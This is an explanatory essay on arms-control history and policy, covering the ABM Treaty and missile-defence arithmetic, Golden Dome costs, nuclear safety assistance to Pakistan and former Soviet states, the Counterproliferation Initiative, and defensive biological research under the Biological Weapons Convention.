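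General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked for a missile defence of 25 cities at a cost of $10 billion over ten years. He said it might save 30–50 million lives. He also said that nobody could predict with confidence how the Soviets would respond, but that any response would be expensive for them and they would face grave uncertainties in planning an attack.

McNamara asked Johnson to consider how Soviet leaders would see the system. If the United States built it and then struck first, the war would kill about 70 million Soviet citizens but only 15 million Americans. Soviet leaders would have to restore their ability to kill some 80 million Americans, and the United States would then expand its own forces. After two decades and $30–40 billion of spending on each side, he said, "We would each end up no better off than we are at present."

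Under the break-even formula, cutting deaths from 80 million to 15 million would justify a fivefold rise in the risk of war. If the Soviets then brought the toll back to 80 million, no rise would be justified. Johnson asked whether the United States would be better off if the Soviets did not react. McNamara agreed that it would, but thought it "inconceivable" that they would not react.

### Glassboro

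Johnson took McNamara to meet Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* summarises their exchanges. Over lunch on 23 June, McNamara urged both countries to limit offensive and defensive weapons together. Kosygin had said that morning that the real cause of tension was the growth of offensive weapons. He was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had pointed out that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and called this a commercial approach to the problem.

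Kosygin had explained his view more fully to British ministers that February, according to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). He accepted that defences are costly and lead the other side to build more offensive weapons. But he was appalled by a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way", and he predicted that any money saved on defence would go into offence. He said that if every country could perfect its defences, nuclear war would be neutralised.

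His moral objection doesn't answer McNamara's claim that the defences would save nobody once the other side had reacted. The prediction about money was a better argument, and it proved largely correct over the next decade.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that two days after the lunch Kosygin still mistakenly believed that the Americans wanted to limit only defences. He also doubted that arms talks could achieve much while the Vietnam War continued. According to an American letter from Moscow published by the National Security Archive (1967), the lunch broke up before McNamara had finished, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later said that the large audience had inhibited McNamara.

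### Why Moscow changed its position

When the SALT negotiations opened in November 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator worried that missile defences were destabilising. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) traces what followed through declassified American papers, which provide only suggestive evidence of the Soviet side's reasons.

One likely reason is that the Moscow system did not work well enough. In August 1970 CIA analysts noted that the Soviets had significantly scaled back their plans for it. They thought this was probably because a determined attacker could saturate the system or exhaust its interceptors. The Soviets were also concerned about the American programme, which had survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. The talks also now covered offensive weapons, as Kosygin had insisted.

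The defences had even led American planners to aim more missiles at Moscow. According to Unredacted (2017), the National Security Archive's blog, US Strategic Air Command assigned about 10% of its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to destroying Soviet missile defences. Many of these missiles were probably aimed at the radars and interceptors around Moscow. Planners targeted the defences even though they knew of countermeasures that would let their warheads evade the interceptors.

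### The arithmetic of action and reaction

Suppose a state wants N warheads to reach their targets, and the defence stops a share e of those it launches. It must then launch

N / (1 − e)

To get the same number of warheads through, an attacker needs twice as many if the defence stops half of them, and ten times as many if it stops 90%. The attacker has to guess e in advance, and a cautious planner will guess high. The last column of the table shows what happens if that guess is wrong and the defence stops only 20%.

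| Share the attacker expects the defence to stop | Warheads launched so that 100 arrive | Warheads that arrive if the defence stops only 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 125 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 160 |
| 80% | 500 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 800 |

A defence that looks better than it is can therefore leave its owner worse off than no defence. McNamara made this point when General John McConnell, the Air Force chief, noted that Soviet defences had forced the United States to spend heavily. McNamara replied that the United States had overreacted and had more than secured its ability to retaliate.

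The formula also treats e as fixed, but a real defence runs out of interceptors. If it has 100 and each has an 80% chance of success, it can stop about 80 warheads, whether 200 arrive or 2,000. The attacker can offset this by adding 80 warheads, so the important comparison is between the cost of 80 warheads and the cost of 100 interceptors and their radars. McConnell said that $2.5 million spent on offence could force the Soviets to spend $80 million on defence, and McNamara answered that this was the point he had been making about ABMs.

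Decoys give the attacker a further advantage. Outside the atmosphere, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If nine convincing decoys accompany each warhead, only about one interceptor in ten will be aimed at a warhead, and 100 interceptors will stop about 8 warheads instead of 80.

All of this assumes that the attacker has the resources to respond. A country with ten missiles and no means of building more can't make up for intercepted missiles by launching twice as many.

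### Defending silos and defending cities

A missile defence can protect a country's people or the missiles it would use to retaliate, and these two uses have nearly opposite effects on a rival.

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a city defence that can stop 100. If the undefended country fires all its warheads first, 900 get through. But if the defended country strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads, its defence can stop the 100 that remain. A modest city defence would therefore do little against a full surprise attack, but it could protect a country that strikes first from retaliation. McNamara was describing this danger when he portrayed Soviet planners as assuming an American first strike.

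Defending missile silos has the reverse effect. More of the defender's missiles survive to retaliate, so a rival gains less by striking first, and the defence does not weaken the rival's own ability to retaliate.

Silos are also easier to defend than cities. Spinardi (2010) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* that the defenders can ignore warheads that are not heading for a silo. They can also wait until the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, where drag strips away the light decoys, and then use a fast short-range interceptor. Protecting some 200 urban areas this way would have taken an impractical number of interceptors, so city defence had to rely on long-range interceptors that met the warheads in space, among the decoys.

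The purpose of the American programme kept changing while the equipment stayed much the same. In September 1967, under pressure from Johnson, McNamara announced a thin defence called Sentinel, directed mainly at China. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would protect silos first and later give the whole country light cover against China or an accidental launch. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told him that Safeguard's supporters held two fundamentally different views. One group wanted to protect the missiles and thought that a thicker defence of cities would start a costly arms race. The other saw the system as a first step towards limiting the damage from a Soviet attack, and expected to propose more city defences later. Soviet planners therefore had good reason not to rely on the programme's stated purpose.

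Safeguard was not much good at defending silos either. The Pentagon estimated that four sites would let 200–300 Minuteman missiles survive an attack by 1,000–1,400 warheads, but that 2,000 warheads would overwhelm the defence. One Army analysis found that the first two sites would save only 20 missiles from an all-out attack. Each site also depended on a single large, vulnerable radar. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the administration that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little militarily.

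### The treaty's terms and Kissinger's reasons

Nixon and Kissinger wanted Safeguard partly to trade for Soviet concessions on offensive missiles. Brzezinski later hoped to use civil defence in the same way. In April 1970 Nixon and Kissinger proposed that each side defend only its capital. According to Burr, they may well have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them get money from Congress for more sites. But Moscow was interested, and strict limits became hard to resist.

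Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two sites, one to defend its capital and one to defend a field of ICBMs, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It banned nationwide defences and any system based at sea, in the air or in space. It also restricted testing, large radars and the conversion of anti-aircraft missiles. Large radars take years to build and satellites can see them, so if a country prepared a nationwide defence, its rival would have years of warning.

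A 1974 protocol cut each country's allowance to one site. The Soviets kept the site defending Moscow, and the Americans kept the one defending missile silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The Grand Forks site became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost at once to close it. By Spinardi's account, it had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. Its closure left the United States with no missile defence of its territory, although the treaty allowed one site. Each superpower relied on its ability to destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. This arrangement has since inspired proposals for AI powers to deter each other by threatening sabotage.

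Kissinger gave two reasons for the treaty when he briefed Congress on 15 June 1972. It ended a potentially dangerous competition in defences, and "it reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". Without it, each side would have built more missiles to get through the other's defences, and then more interceptors to stop the other's added missiles.

Three years earlier Kissinger had advised Nixon that a ban on missile defence was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation more deadly and might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. Carter's officials disagreed over the same assumption, that defences make leaders bolder, when they debated civil defence. Burr's documents suggest that Kissinger accepted strict limits largely because Congress would not pay for a larger system, though the reasons he gave in public may still have been right.

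### The case against the treaty

Critics object that the treaty deliberately left people exposed to attack. McNamara conceded how hard it was to defend a policy that "appeared to be denying protection to our people". The strength of the objection depends on how much protection the treaty ruled out, and in 1972 missile defences offered only weak protection against a Soviet attack.

Ronald Reagan hoped that better technology would change this. In 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences in space, and his administration reinterpreted the treaty to allow it. The Clinton administration ended the programme after ten years and $30 billion in spending because it was not technologically feasible, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026). So the treaty probably did little to reduce the public's safety against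 the Soviet Union in those years.

The treaty also failed to stop the growth of offensive forces. The accompanying agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers but let both sides put several warheads on each missile, and they added thousands. The treaty's supporters can reply that the totals would have been larger if there had been nationwide defences to penetrate, though no one can check this. But the build-up continued after the treaty had banned such defences, so missile defence can have been only one of the reasons for it. This evidence is consistent with Kissinger's claim that the treaty reduced an incentive for the build-up, but not with a claim that it ended the arms race.

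The objection about smaller attackers is the most persuasive. The action-reaction argument applies only to a rival that can react, and a treaty between two superpowers also stopped them from protecting themselves against everyone else. In 1966 McNamara told Johnson that a limited defence had rational uses against an early Chinese missile force, an accidental launch or a small attack meant as blackmail. A single site in North Dakota or around Moscow could not protect a whole country from these threats. By 2001 officials under George W. Bush were citing North Korea and Iraq as the coming threats and calling the treaty a relic of the Cold War.

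### Withdrawal and Russia's new weapons

Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. It later placed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons and described them as Russia's response to these moves. They included a heavy ICBM, a glider that manoeuvres at very high speed, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo.

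The designs partly support his account. Russia could already hit American cities with ordinary missiles. Weapons that swerve, fly around the defences or travel under water are an expensive way to do the same thing, unless the defences might one day improve.

But Soviet engineers had worked on gliders since the 1980s, while the treaty was in force, and the heavy missile replaces an ageing Soviet one that Russia would have had to retire anyway. The 44 interceptors could not stop a Russian attack with hundreds of warheads. Contrary to McNamara's theory, both countries also reduced their deployed strategic warheads after 2002. The withdrawal probably influenced what kinds of weapons Russia built, and it gave Putin a public justification for them, but there is little sign that it made the Russian arsenal larger.

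### Golden Dome after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. This limited the cheapest response to a missile defence, which is to load more warheads onto missiles that have room for them. Both countries are now legally free to do that, while the United States is planning its most ambitious missile defence since Reagan's.

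In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the plan that became known as Golden Dome. His order called for a defence against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which include Russia and China. On 17 September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a narrower plan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A first stage, due by 2028, would use existing equipment to defend against attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technologies such as directed energy.

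The cost estimates differ widely, partly because they cover different systems.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | The whole project | $175 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2025 | Space-based interceptors against a limited number of ICBMs, over 20 years | $161–542 billion |
| Guetlein, March 2026 | The Pentagon's programme, over 10 years | $185 billion |
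| Congressional Budget Office, May 2026 | A system broadly matching Trump's order, over 20 years | $1.2 trillion |
| American Enterprise Institute | One projection of total spending, over 20 years | $3.6 trillion |

*There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the highest figure. Guetlein says outside estimates misunderstand his design. But the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it, and the office called its own figure "one illustrative approach" (Hussein, 2026).

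The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that acquiring the system would cost just over $1 trillion, with space-based interceptors making up about 70% of that. The office assumed 7,800 satellites. According to The Spokesman-Review's *US budget watchdog estimates Golden Dome will cost $1.2 trillion*, such a system could fully engage an attack by a country like North Korea, but a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm it.

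The system needs so many satellites because they orbit the Earth, and few are close enough at any moment to stop a missile in the minutes after launch. Wilkins cites an American Physical Society estimate that stopping one modern solid-fuelled ICBM could take at least 1,600 interceptors. By that estimate, 7,800 could stop about five such missiles launched together. Each satellite costs roughly $90 million in the budget office's design, so defending against one more missile would cost about $140 billion. This figure is very rough, since the two estimates rest on different assumptions, but it is far more than any ICBM costs.

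Supporters say a defence can be useful even if a large attack could overwhelm it. A rival might fire a handful of missiles to frighten the United States into backing down, or to kill its leaders before they could respond. If the defence can stop a handful, the rival has to choose between doing nothing and launching an attack large enough to bring full retaliation. This is deterrence by denial, and the defence it requires is close to the limited system McNamara was willing to accept in 1966. Protecting leaders, like protecting silos, also preserves the ability to retaliate.

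Critics doubt that the technology works and worry about its effect on rivals. Reason quotes William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank, as saying that long-range interceptors have failed many tests that were easier than a real attack. Senator Jeff Merkley objects that the plan explicitly aims to counter Russian and Chinese nuclear forces, which he considers a major change in American policy. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly warned that the project could be destabilising.

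The first stage gives them little reason to build more missiles, because it would hardly affect a large attack. The later plans give them more reason. Space War quotes the Pentagon's 2026 strategy as seeking ways to "cost-effectively defeat large missile barrages". The satellites may never be launched. Flight tests of the space-based interceptors begin only in 2027, and in September the Senate majority leader indicated that an extra $18 billion for the project was unlikely to pass. But planners in Moscow and Beijing have to decide now what to have ready by 2035, and if they wait to see whether the satellites are launched, they may not have time to catch up.

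## Helping new nuclear states keep their weapons safe

Nonproliferation can make the weapons it fails to stop more dangerous. A state that builds a bomb against other countries' wishes cannot openly buy safety equipment or consult experienced designers. It must work in great secrecy and with little testing, as the political scientist Peter Feaver writes in *Proliferation theory and nonproliferation practice* (2014). It may end up with a warhead that could explode in a fire, or a storage site that thieves could enter. Even the United States had a near-disaster when an aircraft crash in Greensboro, North Carolina, triggered five of the six devices needed to set off a nuclear weapon, according to *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (1996), by Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, four American officers.

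Countries with older arsenals can lower these risks by sharing what they know about locks, guards and safe design. This is a form of preparedness, but it may weaken prevention if the next state concludes that it will be accepted and helped after defying efforts to stop it.

### Condemn, strike or assist

Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, model the choice as a contest between the United States and a state that is acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States can keep condemning the programme in the hope that the state will give it up, attack the programme, or drop its opposition and help make the weapons safe. The best choice depends on three factors:

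- American preferences. A purist objects to any new nuclear state, while a pragmatist will accept one to make its weapons safer.
- The kind of state it is: how large, how friendly to the United States, and how willing to take risks.
- How far the state has got. It may have no weapon yet, have one but not have deployed it, be deploying its weapons, or have deployed them fully.

A simple calculation shows how these factors can change the answer. The formulas and numbers are illustrations and do not come from Feaver and Niou. Let V be the harm the United States expects from the arsenal's existence, including deliberate use, and A the harm it expects from accidents, theft and unauthorised use. Pressure has a chance s of persuading the state to disarm. A strike costs C and has a chance k of ending the programme. Assistance removes a share r of A, but it does further harm, E, by encouraging other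 states. The expected harm from each response is then

Condemn: (1 − s)(V + A)

Strike: C + (1 − k)(V + A)

Assist: V + (1 − r)A + E

Assisting is better than condemning when

rA > s(V + A) + E

Assistance is worthwhile only if the harm it removes exceeds the value of the remaining chance of disarmament plus the harm done by encouraging others. The table is for a small, hostile state, with V at 60, A at 40, r at one half and E at 5. As the programme advances, pressure and strikes become less likely to work, and strikes become more dangerous because the state can retaliate.

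| Phase | Chance that pressure works | Chance that a strike works | Cost of a strike | Harm if the US condemns | Harm if it strikes | Harm if it assists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon yet | 50% | 90% | 45 | **50** | 55 | 85 |
| Weapon built but not deployed | 20% | 80% | 50 | 80 | **70** | 85 |
| Deployment under way | 10% | 50% | 150 | 90 | 200 | **85** |
| Full deployment | 5% | 20% | 300 | 95 | 380 | **85** |

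With these numbers, the United States should condemn first, strike if the state builds a weapon, and assist once deployment begins. If the state were large, strikes would do more harm than good at every stage. A purist who put V at 360 would still condemn a fully deployed arsenal, because even a 5% chance of getting rid of it would be worth as much as the safety gained from assistance.

The calculation assumes that the United States knows all these numbers. For a small enemy such as North Korea, Feaver and Niou use a signalling game, in which players try to infer from each other's actions what they cannot observe. The United States does not know how determined North Korea is, and North Korea does not know whether the United States is willing to attack. The game has more than one equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies that neither side would gain by abandoning alone. North Korea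 tries to steer the game towards the equilibrium in which the United States never attacks, even if it is willing to, while the United States tries to steer it towards the one in which North Korea never deploys, however determined it is. An early American offer of safety equipment would probably be a mistake, since it would suggest that the United States had already ruled out an attack.

### Why a promise never to help is hard to believe

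The United States might try to avoid encouraging other states to build nuclear weapons by announcing that it will never help a new nuclear power. But in the last row of the table, the loss is 95 if it keeps that promise and 85 if it breaks it. A state that sees this will expect the United States to help once the weapons exist. A purist's promise is credible because a purist would refuse anyway. Pragmatists therefore have a reason to talk like purists, which makes it reasonable for other governments to doubt anyone who talks that way.

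Frketic and colleagues argue that safety assistance does not violate the policy against proliferation, because it is given only after proliferation has occurred. That is true of the state receiving the help, but the argument doesn't address moral hazard, the effect of such assistance on governments that are still deciding whether to build a bomb.

How much the moral hazard matters depends on why states want nuclear weapons. *Safety, Security, and Stability* (Collins, Durham-Ruiz and colleagues, 1995) lists security, status, bureaucratic interests and domestic politics as motives. Few governments would build a bomb to get fences and training, so the prospect of help could sway only a state that was already close to indifferent. In the last row of the table, assistance remains the better choice until E reaches 15. If another nuclear state, with its weapons made equally safe, would do 80 units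 of harm, assistance would have to raise the chance of such a state emerging by about 19 percentage points to cancel its benefit. That is a large effect for safety equipment alone, but it is more plausible if the help comes with an end to sanctions and recognition as a nuclear power, which are worth far more to a government.

A promise to refuse help is least credible when the new nuclear state would be an ally. According to Dalton (2026), many of the states now most likely to seek nuclear weapons are under American protection, and Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea are among those with some public debate about it. Chevreuil (2026) describes renewed discussion in the United States of "friendly proliferation", in which Washington would let certain allies acquire the weapons or even help them do so. Such help would come before those countries had the weapons, and would mean giving up on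 prevention for them. Dalton calls for clarity in American policy as a first step toward dispelling the belief that one or more allies will inevitably get the bomb. The argument about credibility supports him, because an ally that thinks Washington would eventually accept its bomb has less to fear from starting work on one.

### Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Law can make a refusal more credible by making help harder to give. Article I of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) bars the recognised nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from acting to "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Pakistan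 tested its weapons in 1998, so it is still a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Pakistan never joined the treaty, but the United States did, so Article I limits what Washington may give Pakistan.

The article makes no exception for safety. A fence around a finished warhead does not help anyone build a warhead, so the United States can reasonably argue that the article allows it. A lock inside the warhead is harder to justify, because it becomes part of the weapon and the supplier may have to discuss the weapon's design. The wording is ambiguous about measures that fall between these two.

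The legal line roughly follows a practical one, because some safety measures also make an arsenal more useful in war.

| Kind of help | Danger it reduces | How it could make the arsenal more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, alarms and guard training | Theft | Very little, though it frees some money |
| Background checks and rules against working alone | Misuse by insiders | Leaders may trust more people with weapons |
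| Coded locks inside warheads | Unauthorised use | Leaders may send weapons to units in the field |
| Explosives that resist fire and impact | Accidental explosion | Weapons become safer to move and keep ready |
| Early warning and better-protected launchers | A hasty launch in a crisis | The arsenal becomes harder to destroy |

In *More Will Be Worse*, the political scientist Scott Sagan supports sharing technology that improves only safety and security. He warns that a broader policy could backfire if it led new nuclear states to believe they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. Locks, for example, might make each weapon safer while the number of weapons ready to fire increased. Collins and colleagues want to go further. Their possible measures include early warning and survivability, which they see as ways to keep rivals from acting rashly. They have a point, since a government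 that fears losing its weapons may fire them early. But these are also the measures a new nuclear state would most want for military reasons, and they would be the hardest to reconcile with Article I.

### American help to Pakistan

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began a secret programme to help Pakistan protect its nuclear arsenal. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) put its cost at almost $100 million over six years. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* estimated that this was about 1% of all American aid to the country. According to the Center for American Progress, the aid included fences, intrusion detectors, electronic surveillance, identification systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment. The United States also paid for training and a nuclear security training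 centre.

The United States withheld permissive action links from Pakistan. These keep a weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right codes. The United States had previously helped France and Russia with sensitive nuclear security matters, as Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) notes, but both were nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. The NZ Herald reports that some officials feared Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. Pakistan also had reason to be wary of the links, because whoever designed them might know how to disable the weapon.

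Pakistan was more afraid that the United States wanted to seize or destroy its arsenal. To help protect a warhead well, an adviser needs to know where it is and how guards move it, and an attacker would want the same information. Pakistan kept these details to itself. According to Sanger and Broad, General Khalid Kidwai, who led Pakistan's nuclear safety effort, acknowledged in 2006 that he had received "international" help. American officials disagreed about whether Pakistan's secrecy had undercut the programme. The training centre was behind schedule, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, wrote that the cooperation suffered from mutual suspicion.

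The fear of seizure may have made the weapons less safe. In May 2011 American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without the government's permission. Deccan Herald's *Pakistan's nuclear weapons vulnerable to theft*, which summarises a joint report by The Atlantic and the National Journal, says Pakistan then stepped up its efforts to hide and disperse nuclear components. According to the joint report, Pakistan moved parts without armoured, well-defended convoys, presumably because convoys attract attention. The report's sources were unnamed, so the details are uncertain, but a state that fears a raid more than a theft has good reason to behave this way.

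Nobody outside the two governments can say how much the $100 million achieved. There is no public record of anyone stealing a Pakistani warhead, but there was none before 2001 either. The equipment also had little bearing on the worst known leak, the black market in nuclear technology run by A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's own programme. Khan was in charge of the laboratory, so fences would not have stopped him.

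The evidence that the help encouraged other states is just as weak. The United States lifted many of its sanctions on Pakistan in the weeks after 11 September because it needed Pakistan's support in Afghanistan. A government considering its own bomb would have learned more from that than from a small programme that both countries kept quiet. Pakistan's arsenal has kept growing, but its rivalry with India is enough to explain that. So the case does not show that safety assistance leads to proliferation, though it suggests that the assistance achieves less when the recipient regards the helper as a possible attacker.

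### Securing and dismantling Soviet weapons

The same kind of help worked much better in the former Soviet Union. When the country broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were in the new states of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. That year Congress created the Nunn–Lugar programme to pay for securing and dismantling them. Les Aspin, President Bill Clinton's first defence secretary, worried that "loose nukes" (weapons, materials or know-how) might reach the black market, and that unemployed weapons experts might work for other governments.

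The Stimson Center credits the programme with eliminating more than 7,000 warheads and 387 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for over 15,000 bombs, and with involving more than 100,000 former Soviet scientists in peaceful research. The uranium figure probably includes material that the United States bought for reactor fuel under a separate agreement. Bell et al. (2023) count the decisions of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up their weapons among the successes of American nonproliferation policy.

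Here the same money served prevention and preparedness. Removing and dismantling Ukraine's warheads ensured they couldn't explode by accident and left one less arsenal in the world. Guarding uranium in Russia protected against theft and kept the next proliferator from obtaining the material that is hardest to make. Better guards in Pakistan also kept material from spreading, but there the United States was helping a state keep its weapons, whereas Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan received help to get rid of theirs.

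They had also inherited the weapons, so helping them did not reward a violation. Russia did keep its arsenal, but the NPT already recognised it as a nuclear power. These conditions are unusual, which limits how far the programme's lessons apply to states like Pakistan or North Korea. The Bush administration tried to achieve the same success in Pakistan, whose government had no intention of giving anything up. Even the agreement with Ukraine would be harder to reach today, because Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and later invaded it.

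### The Defense Counterproliferation Initiative

On 7 December 1993 Aspin announced a broader policy for the countries that prevention would not stop, in a speech reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Counterproliferation Initiative*. He said more than 20 countries had or were developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and trade was spreading the technology, so denying them materials would no longer be enough. "We are adding the task of protection to the task of prevention," he said. The Pentagon would seek missile defences for troops and allies, bombs that could reach underground bunkers, better ways to hunt mobile missiles, and three times as many defence experts at the intelligence community's Nonproliferation Center.

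In *DOD's Counterproliferation Initiative*, Chris Williams, who worked for the House Armed Services Committee, writes that supporters of arms control regarded the speech as a declaration of war on diplomacy and treaties, because Aspin seemed to suggest that these were bound to fail. They also feared preventive attacks, which Ashton Carter, one of Aspin's officials, had appeared to endorse before his appointment. The timing did not help, because the United States was negotiating with North Korea about its nuclear programme. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Pentagon officials denied any intention of influencing the talks.

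Aspin had anticipated the charge that protection meant resignation to proliferation. Prevention, he said, "remains our preeminent goal", and protection would strengthen it in three ways. It would promote agreement about how serious the threat was. It would make the weapons less useful in war while nonproliferation kept them expensive to acquire, so fewer governments would want them. And it would make the neighbours of a new nuclear state less vulnerable, giving them less reason to build a bomb themselves.

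The argument about neighbours is the strongest. A country with good missile defences and a reliable ally has less need of nuclear weapons. The argument about usefulness, deterrence by denial, fits chemical and biological weapons better than nuclear ones, since masks and vaccines can protect troops from germs but not from a nuclear blast. Aspin's own analysis also weakens this argument, because he observed that nuclear weapons could serve as an equaliser against America's unmatched conventional forces. Collins and colleagues suspected that other governments had drawn the same lesson from the 1991 Gulf War. Better bunker-busting bombs widen the gap in conventional strength, so they may give a weak state more reason to want nuclear weapons.

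The initiative did not take much money from prevention. Pentagon officials had talked of spending up to $400 million a year, but the armed services resisted because they expected the money to come out of their own budgets. Admiral William Owens, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had commanders review which projects deserved funds, and Williams reports that planned spending for 1996–2000 fell to about $60–80 million. The Department of Defense gives a higher figure for 1996, a request of $165.2 million that included $57 million for defence against cruise missiles. Both sums were small compared with the $3.8 billion the Pentagon was already spending on related programmes, and the initiative competed for money with tanks and aircraft rather than with diplomacy.

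The State Department defended its role by asking the National Security Council staff for formal definitions, which placed counterproliferation under the wider nonproliferation effort. The Pentagon, in its own account of the initiative, listed preventing the spread of weapons first among four objectives and said the order was deliberate. Williams had a different complaint, that Aspin had started with equipment when he should first have asked how the forces would fight. In May 1995 Clinton made counterproliferation a mission of the regional military commands. That month the members of the NPT agreed to extend it indefinitely, so the initiative had evidently not persuaded them that prevention was finished. But they had many other reasons to keep the treaty, so their decision is little evidence of whether the initiative weakened it somewhat.

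The initiative fits less easily with safety assistance. To get assistance, a new nuclear state has to tell American experts something about how it stores and moves its weapons. Bombs that can destroy bunkers and sensors that can find mobile launchers give it a reason to keep those facts secret. A government can help its friends and prepare to strike its enemies, but Pakistan was never sure whether the United States considered it a friend or an enemy.

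## Defensive research on biological weapons

Research on defences against a disease can help to cause an outbreak, because scientists may have to keep, grow or alter the germ itself. A rival government can also mistake their laboratory for a weapons programme.

### The treaty's exemption for protective work

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans germs and toxins intended as weapons, along with the means of spreading them. The ban on germs is not absolute, as the International Committee of the Red Cross points out in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I, which the National Academies reprint, prohibits states from holding germs only in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may keep a small amount of a deadly germ to test a vaccine, but a state may not store enough to fill bombs.

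Whether a project is legal depends largely on its purpose, which outsiders cannot observe. Developing vaccines and developing weapons require similar training and equipment, and some of the same germs. A stock of several tonnes of anthrax would suggest a weapons programme, since no vaccine trial needs that much, but a small stock is consistent with either purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research. Observers often judge a programme by its intent, which they tend to infer from what they already think of the government. Compliance with the ABM Treaty was easier to check, because satellites could photograph large radars.

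### The secret American projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad) revealed that the United States had been secretly copying the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. The work had begun under President Clinton, with the stated aim of understanding the threat. According to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger), the work included a facility for producing biological agents, a model of a biological bomb, and plans for a new strain of anthrax.

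The Bush administration acknowledged the programme the same day. RFE/RL (2001) reported that Ari Fleischer, the White House spokesman, said it complied fully with international agreements. According to International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001), the Pentagon said it was studying whether to make the new strain to find out how much it threatened American troops and the public. If an enemy might have a strain that defeats the vaccine, the surest way to find out whether the vaccine works is to test it against that strain.

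Some American officials thought the projects tested the limits of the treaty. The anthrax strain is easier to justify than the model bomb, because the treaty's exception for protective purposes appears only in the clause on germs. The clause on equipment bans anything designed to spread them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The administration could answer that engineers had designed the model for tests, with no hostile purpose. But the United States had once argued, in a dispute over another country's reservation to the treaty, that the ban covers items intended to be *capable* of hostile use. A more realistic test model is more useful to defenders but also harder to distinguish from a weapon.

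Any other government could give the same explanation. If Iraq had secretly built a germ factory and a model bomb that year and called them research on the threat, Washington would hardly have accepted it. The disclosures also came only weeks after the United States had rejected an internationally negotiated protocol for enforcing the treaty. Other countries therefore had to rely on American assurances about projects the United States had not told them about.

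Even so, Brugger found little international reaction. The Acronym Institute (2001) lists an Associated Press report that the anthrax plan worried Russians, but there is no sign that the projects prompted another state to start a weapons programme. The attacks of 11 September dominated the news a week later, so the muted response may be weak evidence of how governments would have reacted otherwise.

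Secrecy made the suspicion worse than it had to be. The government had good reason not to publish instructions for building an arsenal, but it could have announced that the projects existed, what they were for and who supervised them.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to three media offices and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five of them died, according to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011). In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for the Army. Ivins killed himself that July as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

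The FBI asked the National Research Council to review the science behind its investigation. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the Council's committee agreed the FBI had identified the strain correctly, but found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. The Associated Press (2011) quoted a committee member as saying that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated". The committee's doubts weaken the case against Ivins without implicating anyone else, but the FBI also relied on ordinary detective work, which the committee did not review.

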